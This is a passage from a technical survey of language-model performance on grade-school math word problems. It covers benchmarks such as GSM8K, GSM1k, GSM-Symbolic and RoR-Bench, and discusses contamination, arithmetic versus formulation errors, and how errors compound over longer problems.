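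Llama-3 8B still formulated more than half of the symbolic expressions incorrectly, and changing which letters stood for the numbers lowered its accuracy by up to another five points. GPT-4o-mini did the marking by judging whether two symbolic expressions were equivalent, and it agreed with human judgments on 94 percent of a sample of 120. In both of the disagreements that the paper prints, it had accepted a wrong expression.

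With steps, Llama-3 8B must have solved at least 64.8 percent of the original problems, since that was its gain, but it wrote the right symbolic expression for only 56.7 percent. This is odd if a right answer requires the right formulation. One possible explanation is that the model had seen some of the original problems in training, and Cheng and colleagues mention that such leakage may have inflated the gains.

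Another possible explanation is that the symbolic version is harder than ordinary formulation. In one GSM8K problem, Jerry's red chickens lay 3 eggs a day and his white chickens lay 5 (apparently per chicken). He collects 42 eggs a day and has two more white chickens than red. How many red chickens does he have? A solver with numbers can subtract the 10 eggs from the two extra white chickens, then divide the remaining 32 by 8 to get 4. The symbolic version requires the whole solution as a single formula, (z − u × y)/(x + y), where x, y, z and u stand for 3, 5, 42 and 2. Ordinary solutions don't need that formula because they alternate between formulating a step and calculating it. If this is the explanation, the models were better at formulation than their symbolic scores suggest, which strengthens the finding about the bottleneck. Written steps may also help formulation by more than 6.7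 points, because they let a model plan one step at a time.

### What the written steps are for

Cobbe and colleagues had seen the effect of written steps in 2021. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the same effect in newer models on 800 GSM8K problems:

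| | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.9% | 93.8% |

Written steps are usually thought to help because a model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. If each operation needs the result of the one before, a long enough chain exceeds that limit. A model that writes down 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 can read the 22 back and start afresh from there. As this explanation predicts, Kurtulush found that accuracy without written steps fell steadily as problems required more dependent operations, but stayed roughly level with them. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, written steps added less than 5 points.

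The SVAMP results fit the same explanation. SVAMP problems take one operation, so there are no intermediate results to track, and even the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models calculated well, often better than they formulated the problems. On GSM8K, what Cheng and colleagues call arithmetic computation therefore requires both doing each operation correctly and doing several in a row without writing anything down, and the models mostly lacked the second ability.

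Much stronger models have the same weakness. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer arithmetic expressions immediately, with no reasoning. Each expression had five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. Gemini 3 Pro got 53 percent right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 47 percent and GPT-5.2 got 25 percent. These expressions are harder than anything in GSM8K, with negative numbers and division that rounds down, but a patient child with a pencil could solve them.

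### Why CMATH found the opposite

The Chinese dataset CMATH seems to contradict all this. Wei and colleagues labelled each problem with two numbers. One was how many reasoning steps it takes, which people counted by hand. The other was how many digits there are in the longest number in the problem or its answer, which a program counted. Adding the price of gloves at 12.4 yuan to the price of a hat at 35.7 yuan takes one step and has three digits. Another problem has a box of six-legged crickets and eight-legged spiders with 66 legs in all, and asks how many crickets there are. It takes five steps but has only two digits. (The official answer is 3, although 7 crickets and 3 spiders also have 66 legs.)

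All ten models did worse as the number of steps or digits rose. Wei and colleagues concluded from the slopes of the graphs that steps generally mattered more. They used steps to measure reasoning and digits to measure arithmetic, so by their measures reasoning was the bigger obstacle.

The models in CMATH were free to write out their work, and that may explain much of the difference. Wei and colleagues gave them only the problem, and a typical response contained several paragraphs of reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning without being asked. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a model that had instructions only about how to word its final sentence still did so for 96 percent of GSM8K problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, written steps removed most of the calculation errors, so a study that allows written steps should find that formulation matters more.

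The two studies also classify difficulty differently. Cheng and colleagues treat a problem with five steps and small numbers as a test of calculation, because it is hard to calculate in one go, but CMATH classifies the same difficulty as reasoning. Extra steps also add calculations, each of which can go wrong.

The evidence from CMATH is weaker. Steps and digits both rise with grade, from averages of 1.3 steps and 1.9 digits in grade 1 to 3.0 steps and 3.2 digits in grade 6, and Wei and colleagues plotted each separately without holding the other constant. It is also unclear whether one more step adds as much difficulty as one more digit. Cheng and colleagues' design separates reasoning from arithmetic better because it tests each skill on the same problems.

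### How well the best models calculate

Small models still calculate badly when they have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models of up to about 3 billion parameters on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four, and the models scored between 25 and 61 percent. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average, whereas the formulation error about the dogs gave an answer that was off by 62 percent. The size of a mistake may therefore be a clue to its cause, but not a reliable one, because formulation errors can also be small, such as leaving out a single penny.

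The leading models of 2025 made mistakes on long additions. Bie and colleagues asked for "just the answer" to sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. At least 88 percent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 63 percent of GPT-5's, fitted one of two patterns. The model had either shifted one number sideways before adding or misjudged a borderline carry, for example by carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9. For some models, each borderline carry seemed to go wrong independently with some probability p, so the chance of getting n of them right was (1 − p)ⁿ. A calculation like 36 + 110 has no borderline carries, but longer numbers have more of them, so accuracy falls with length.

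Current models do far better. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand sent 220 additions and multiplications to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched on and no mention of tools. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and every sum of numbers with up to 100 digits. They made mistakes only on sums of 300-digit and 1,000-digit numbers, and got 217, 216 and 207 of the 220 problems right, respectively. Each length had only 20 problems, but each model got all 180 of the shorter problems right, which makes an error rate above 2 percent on them unlikely.

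Models that can multiply 20-digit numbers will rarely make mistakes on the simple calculations in GSM8K, as long as they can write out their work. Grade-school problems are therefore no longer much of a test of arithmetic for the best models. When one of these models gets a problem wrong, it has probably misread the problem or set it up incorrectly, or the answer key is wrong.

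## Whether correct answers come from reasoning or from remembered problems

A model may answer a question correctly only because it saw the question and its published answer in training, a problem called contamination. The official answer to the question about Tina's party is 11, but the correct answer is 14, so a model that answered 11 would probably be remembering the official answer.

Memory can help a model in at least three ways, and each calls for a different experiment.

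- The model may remember an exact problem and its answer. New problems of the same kind expose this, and so do old problems with new numbers. Both are cheap at grade-school level. Any careful adult can write a problem and another can check it in minutes, and a program can calculate the answer for new numbers from the old formula.
- The model may remember a template, such as "cans in the packs minus cans the guests drink", and fill in whatever numbers it finds. New numbers don't expose this, because the template still works. A small change to the story does, for example if the guests bring sodas instead of drinking them. In a story of three or four sentences, a writer can change one phrase and see at once what the new answer should be.
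- The model may rely on surface cues, such as subtracting whenever it sees the word "left". Deleting the question or ignoring the order of the words exposes this, because a solver that still gets the right answer didn't need what was missing. This experiment needs no new problems at all.

### Solvers that did not need the question

Surface cues were a serious problem in the programs that preceded today's chatbots. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) trained small neural networks to turn word problems into arithmetic expressions, using complete problems from two standard collections, MAWPS and ASDiv-A, and then tested them on problems with the final question removed. It also tested a network that received the whole problem but no information about word order.

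| | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver, complete problems | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Same solver, question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% |
| Network without word order, complete problems | 77.9% | 51.2% |
| Always guessing the most common formula | 17.7% | 21.2% |

Some problems can be answered without the question, because it is easy to guess. If John had 8 balloons and lost 2, most people would guess that the question is how many he has left. Part of the result in the second row therefore reflects how predictable the questions were.

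The errors of the network that didn't use word order are harder to justify, because it usually based its answer on a single word. When John delivered 3 letters to every house and visited 8 houses, the network relied on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the story gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the network still multiplied, this time 24 by 3, and answered 72.

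The same paper introduced SVAMP, a set of small variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A. In one example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. How many does Jack have now? The answer is 8 − 3 = 5, and the paper gives three variations:

- The question is about Mary's pens, so the answer is 5 + 3 = 8.
- Mary gives Jack 3 pens, so the answer is 8 + 3 = 11.
- The story mentions the gift before the starting numbers, and the answer is still 5.

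The original and any one of these form a minimal pair, meaning two problems that differ in a single feature. A solver that gets the original right but still answers 5 when Mary is the giver has missed who gave pens to whom. The best solvers of 2021 got less than half of SVAMP right. (The pens problem has a weakness of its own. The right answer, 5, is also the number of pens Mary starts with, so a solver could get it by copying.)

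These networks were trained on a couple of thousand problems at most, so their failures are weak evidence about modern language models. But they had scored over 80 percent on tests that researchers took seriously, and many had moved on to harder problems because they considered the easy ones solved.

### A new set of problems to compare with GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether modern models remember exact problems. Scale AI, the data company where they work, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and has to sell them at $44 each to make $24.

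If g is the share of problems that a model can solve unaided, and m is the share that it gets right only because it remembers them, it will score g + m on the old test and g on the new one. The gap is then m, but only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues went to some trouble over this. They asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K and threw out problems on which two people got different answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check, and they dropped another 170 to match the size of the answers. They then compared the two sets in three ways:

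- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, and guessing would give 20 percent.
- Fourteen people worked against the clock for 15 minutes on each set. On average they solved 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which learned from text older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that solves around 80 percent of problems, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points, but 8 is far too large. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini,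 showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on the new set.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, as expected if they had seen the test in training. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memory probably explains only part of the gaps.

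Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the GSM8K ones.

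### New names and numbers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is cheap compared with writing university mathematics, but templates are cheaper still. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. Each template came with conditions, for instance that a division must come out whole. The team, most of whom work at Apple, tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that require further work. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

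| | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names in the problems changed, but fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models' training data had included the test questions. They hypothesised that current models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

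A model that has memorized the answer for a particular set of numbers would handle new names but fail on new numbers. A model that reasons well but makes more mistakes when the arithmetic gets harder would do the same, so this difference doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering.

### How much of the variation is chance

Each model's score also varied across the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart, although the tests differed only in names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this as a sign of fragile reasoning.

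Chance alone could produce at least that much variation. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is √(Np(1 − p)). For 100 questions and p = 0.79, that is about 4.1, compared with the 3.0 actually observed for Gemma. With a standard deviation of 4.1, the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart.

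ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the paper, explains why the real variation is smaller. The 50 tests all use the same 100 templates, and some templates are much easier than others. If pₜ is the chance of solving template t, the variance is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the templates. Templates that the model always or never solves add nothing to this sum.

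Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who understands a question should get every version right, so that each pₜ is 0 or 1 and the total never varies. That is a reasonable standard for sums a child could do on paper, and the models they tested don't meet it. But the variation measures unreliability, since it comes from templates that a model solves in some versions and not in others. Recall would instead produce a higher score on the original problems than on the new versions.

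Many of those differences are also within the range of chance. Phi-3.5-mini's score dropped 5.9 points, but its original score of 88 percent is based on 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of more than 6 points either way. According to the analysis in ICLR Blogposts, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Three did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are doubtful, because in the table of scores the basic and instruct versions of each model have exactly the same average on the new questions, which looks like a copying error. Across models there was still a weak tendency to do worse on the new versions.

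Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and had the result for every question, which the earlier critics lacked. They found a significant change for 8 of the 20 models in an analysis that allowed for some templates being harder than others.

Comparing a model's results on each original problem and its altered version also helps, because a net drop in accuracy can hide different patterns. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) does this for 1,000 questions. A model that solves 50 problems only in their original form, and none only in their altered form, has the same net drop as one that solves 150 only in the original form and 100 only in the altered form. Recall would produce the first pattern, while the second looks more like inconsistency.

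### Larger numbers are harder to add

Some drops in accuracy are too large to be chance but may have a cause other than memory. In the original version of one *GSM-Symbolic* problem, there are 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 14 bouncy balls. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200. Both are always larger than in the original, so the template can't produce the original problem.

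The critique in ICLR Blogposts estimated how this affects the arithmetic. From tests on plain addition, it calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6 percent of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost overall. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under 1 point. These estimates cover only one template, and the models did the additions outside a word problem.

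Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall than the originals. Once they allowed for this, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for four of their eight models. They also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt, for instance to get the model to write a program. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote programs, so arithmetic errors probably caused it. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, which specialises in mathematics, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

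Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. If a typical solution has four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7 to 93.4 percent, which accounts for a little over 2 of the nearly 8 points the model lost. Both analyses therefore suggest that arithmetic explains only part of Gemma's drop, and that memory is a likely cause of the rest.

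### Adding steps

The versions with extra clauses test whether a model can solve problems that depart from a familiar template. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the total 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The second gives a 25 percent discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

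Most of the smaller models did much worse with each added clause, and their scores also varied more. The extra variation is expected, because a score varies most when the chance of a correct answer is one half, and the scores were falling towards that. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 11 points with the first added clause and 26 with the second. If each clause had cut the score by the same proportion, the second drop would have been under 10 points.

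Mirzadeh and colleagues took the accelerating decline as a sign of pattern-matching, but the second clause may simply be harder than the first. In the phone problem, the first clause adds another price band, while the second requires the solver to check a condition and take a percentage. The results are consistent with both explanations. The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at those problems but worse at ones with two added clauses, which suggests that it had learned a type of problem rather than a general skill. However, o1-preview did about equally well at every level, so not all language models show the decline.

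### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

By 2025, some researchers no longer considered changing only a problem's numbers a useful test. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) told their problem writers to avoid such changes because models handled them well. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, tests whether models rely on remembered templates. It has 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary-school level. Each pair contains a classic problem from the internet and one that looks almost the same but needs a completely different solution.

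In one pair of problems, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong.

| | Classic problem | Altered problem | Altered, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
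| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |

The warning in the last column stated that the problem was correct and that the models should follow its literal meaning. It tested whether their wrong answers came from detecting the change but treating it as a typing error. Scores rose only slightly with the warning.

Unsolvable problems don't explain the large drop in scores on the altered set. Including 32 of them may have been unfair, since models seldom account for the possibility that a problem has no solution, and no model recognised more than 15 percent of them. But leaving them out raises o1's score only to about 34 percent and DeepSeek-R1's to about 28 percent.

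RoR-Bench provides the best evidence in these studies that strong models sometimes follow a remembered template. The size of the drop in accuracy is less informative, because the benchmark uses classic problems that leading models could already solve, with changes chosen to mislead a hasty reader. People also miss small changes to familiar puzzles. The benchmark does not estimate how often resemblance to a known problem misleads models on ordinary problems.

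### Newer models and other languages

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, made templates from 248 grade-school problems in nine languages, from English and Chinese to Yoruba and Twi, and tested models on five new versions of each. They switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it as low as possible, but asked them to explain their steps. These are the scores, in percent, when only the numbers changed:

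| | English, original | English, new numbers | All nine, original | All nine, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.2 |

GPT-4.1's 15-point drop in English is surprising, given that the older GPT-4o's score barely fell on *GSM-Symbolic*. Faulty questions can't explain most of the drop, because Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the official answer on 94.4 percent of the same test.

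When the problems were given new numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost between 11 and 14 points in each of the nine languages. If it had memorised the English test, one would expect the largest loss in English, so a cause common to all the languages, such as harder arithmetic, fits better. This isn't conclusive, because the prompt told the models to reason in English, and a model that translates a problem into English may also recognise it. When the new versions also contained an irrelevant sentence, losses were larger in languages with little training text, with a median of 12 to 14 points in Twi and under 5 in Chinese.

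*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) keeps the original numbers so that the arithmetic doesn't get harder. From the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*, Golsefid generated 4,473 tests, most of which reworded, misspelled, reformatted or padded a problem without changing its answer. The stronger of the four models, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still performed well when the wording and layout changed, so they were not relying on the exact text, though a model could in principle still recognise a problem by its numbers. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) similarly reports losses of 9 to 11 percent for smaller models on reworded high-school problems, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

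All four models Golsefid tested did badly when a problem had an impossible premise. Like earlier models on RoR-Bench, they calculated an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one. But they reliably noticed when a problem left out essential information.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated part of the original experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the questions with new names and numbers. It describes this benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. But Apple had published those questions, so newer models may have been trained on them too. Anyone can easily avoid this problem by using the templates to generate new numbers on the day of the test.

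### Which models the premise holds for

The leading models since 2024 do nearly as well on new problems as on old ones, so their correct answers to ordinary grade-school problems mostly don't depend on having seen the problem before.

Smaller open models such as Phi-2 and Gemma 2 9B can solve problems they have never seen, but their GSM8K scores overstate how many by 5 to 10 points, so comparisons of such models should use new problems. It is unclear whether fast models with little or no extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, rely on remembered problems, because their lower scores when a problem's numbers are changed may come from arithmetic errors.

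Memorized solution templates are harder to rule out, even for strong models. A model that relies on them can still score well when only the numbers are new, and the reasoning models of early 2025 often applied a familiar solution to a problem that had been changed so that it no longer fit. A correct answer to a standard problem is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out the right method, but weaker evidence that it would detect when a story required a different one.

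## Whether the skill carries over to longer problems and other tasks

Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi preferred elementary problems partly because the skills involved should carry over to other domains. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for three different things, which a primary school can illustrate:

- Length: a child who can multiply two numbers can also work out a long shopping bill.
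- Prediction: children with high marks in multiplication also have high marks in reading.
- Training: practice in multiplication makes a child a better reader.

Across a whole school, marks in arithmetic and reading are correlated because ten-year-olds are better than six-year-olds at both. A teacher can't tell from this whether multiplication practice improves reading, or whether a pupil who multiplies well will get through forty questions without a mistake. The same applies to language models, so transfer to longer problems and transfer to other tasks each need their own evidence.

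### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will solve about 95 percent of 5-step problems (0.99⁵) but only about 61 percent of 50-step problems (0.99⁵⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can finish. If p is its accuracy per step, its chance of finishing falls to s after about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. With s set at one half, the formula gives the last column here:

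| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 50 steps | Length it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 693 steps |

A rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 percent per step adds only 5 points to the score on five-step problems, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish. A test of short problems therefore understates how much a good model has improved.

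Real models do worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, without writing out any steps. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

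Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To test for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier totals with wrong ones. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will continue a text full of errors with another error. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes had no such effect on Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on.

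Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, these limits imply about 99.99 percent accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.8 percent for Gemini. These figures are rough because a model can add numbers in groups and correct its own mistakes. On five-step problems, models with those accuracies would score 99.95 and 99.1 percent. That difference is smaller than the 1.7 percent of GSM8K problems that OpenAI estimated were broken or ambiguous, so GSM8K scores could easily fail to show an eighteenfold difference in the length a model can handle.

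### Two easy problems in a row

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) used a test closer to GSM8K than a running total is. The test, Compositional GSM, joins GSM8K test problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, there are 27 unicorns left in the world. A third of them, 9, live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those, 6, are female. In the second problem, that 6 becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Zack's is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

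If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second ones when it sees them separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model with 90 percent on each should get 81 percent. Hosseini and colleagues measured S₂ on the second problems with their new numbers already filled in, so the comparison allows for any change in difficulty. On 1,200 pairs, most models fell short, and the cheaper model in each family fell further short than the expensive one:

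| Larger model | Points below expected | Smaller model | Points below expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.0 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90 percent on GSM8K itself, so their ordinary scores gave no warning of this.

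Most models did about as well on the altered second problems as on the originals, so contamination doesn't explain the gaps. Hosseini and colleagues found two causes. Some models failed the first problem more often when a second one followed it in the prompt, although the second had no bearing on it. Many also failed the second problem more often than usual after getting the first one right. Writing a program with a separate function for each problem helped the small models most, and more than doubled Mistral 7B's score. A program also does the arithmetic, so these gains don't show how much of the difficulty came from keeping the two problems apart.

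In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made longer chains of word problems for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One chain begins with a babysitter's pay, uses ten times that answer as the price of a wallet, and ends with the number of pages a man writes in a year.

| Problems in the chain | Expected from compounding | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 82.8% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% |
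| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% |

Motwani and colleagues concluded that long problems need a skill that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They wrote the chance of still being right after problem j as the chance of being right after problem j − 1, multiplied by p × σⱼ, where p is the accuracy on single problems and σⱼ is the reliability of everything else that position j in a chain requires. For the second problem, σ is 0.351 ÷ 0.685, or about one half. That may be too low, because the expected figures assume that problems with altered numbers are as easy as the originals. But compounding alone can't explain such a large shortfall, which agrees with what Hosseini and colleagues found for other small models.

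### Deeper, wider and more tangled problems

Problems can grow in ways other than as a chain of steps. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates word problems from proof trees, in which the leaves are the facts in the story, each step combines facts or earlier results, and the root is the answer. In one example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has more apples than Sam by that same difference, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19.

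The depth of a tree is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer, and its width is the number of facts. The apple problem has a depth of two and a width of five. Opedal and colleagues call a problem linear if every step uses at most one earlier result. The apple problem is nonlinear because its last step uses both the 27 and the 8, so a solver has to remember the 27 while working out the 8.

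In tests of 400 problems at each setting, accuracy generally fell as linear problems went from 6 steps deep to 10, though Llama 3 70B stayed almost perfect. Most models had more trouble with wide problems than with deep ones. This surprised Opedal and colleagues because they counted adding up everybody's apples as one step, but adding eleven numbers takes ten additions, so the wide problems were not really shorter.

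Nonlinear problems were much harder. The accuracy of all five main models, including GPT-4o, approached zero on the deepest ones. Models usually did considerably worse on a nonlinear problem of depth 3 than on a linear one of depth 9, though both have ten facts. Part of the difficulty comes from the wording. Nonlinear problems depend on sentences that equate one difference with another, like the one that equates Lucy's lead over Sam with the gap between John and Emily. Such sentences are probably rare in training text, and Opedal and colleagues found errors there as well as at steps that needed an earlier result. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did better on nonlinear problems, but Opedal and colleagues could still create a set on which they solved only 5 and 11 percent.

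*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extended these problems with new kinds of event, such as two people swapping their apples. On trees up to nine steps deep, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored 55 percent and GPT-4o scored 15 percent, even though a problem counted as solved if any of five tries succeeded. With 20 problems per setting, a score of 55 percent has a standard error of 11 points. As the formulas became deeper in a separate logic task with four options, o1's accuracy fell from 100 to 35 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

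Malek and colleagues stress that their longer tasks are more tedious but not a harder kind of problem. They attribute the failures to small errors that add up, losing track of who has what, and guessing instead of working through every case. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that a model that fails a long task may still have the right method. As with single problems, a model can formulate the solution correctly and still make mistakes in executing it.

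Results from 2026 show strong models making fewer such slips without escaping them:

- *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested chains of simple deductions, of the kind that link A to C through B. DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning broke down after a single link. DeepSeek-R1 made errors less than 1 percent of the time, but more often as the chains grew.
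- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini solved every algebra problem with up to four chained steps and none with five. The paper attributes such failures to compounding, but compounding produces a gradual decline. A drop from 100 percent to zero in one step suggests a limit of some other kind.
- *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) varied the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. Small Qwen3 models wrote each problem in Lean, a formal language, and a computer did the sums. This made longer numbers less of a problem at all three model sizes, but extra operations at only two of them, since a computer can't help a model that has combined the quantities wrongly.
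- *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gave current models long jobs at a computer's command line, divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 percent of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash 74 percent. Over six segments, that left 47 and 16 percent of runs still correct.

The last result illustrates how much a modest difference per step matters, but it doesn't confirm that errors are independent. The 88 and 74 percent are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the share of runs that got through all six steps, whatever the pattern of errors. Command-line work also requires skills that word problems don't test.

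A model must be good at short problems to solve long ones, but that is far from enough. The strongest models of 2024 carried their ability over to two problems in a row, while small models mostly did not.

### What a correlation between tests can show

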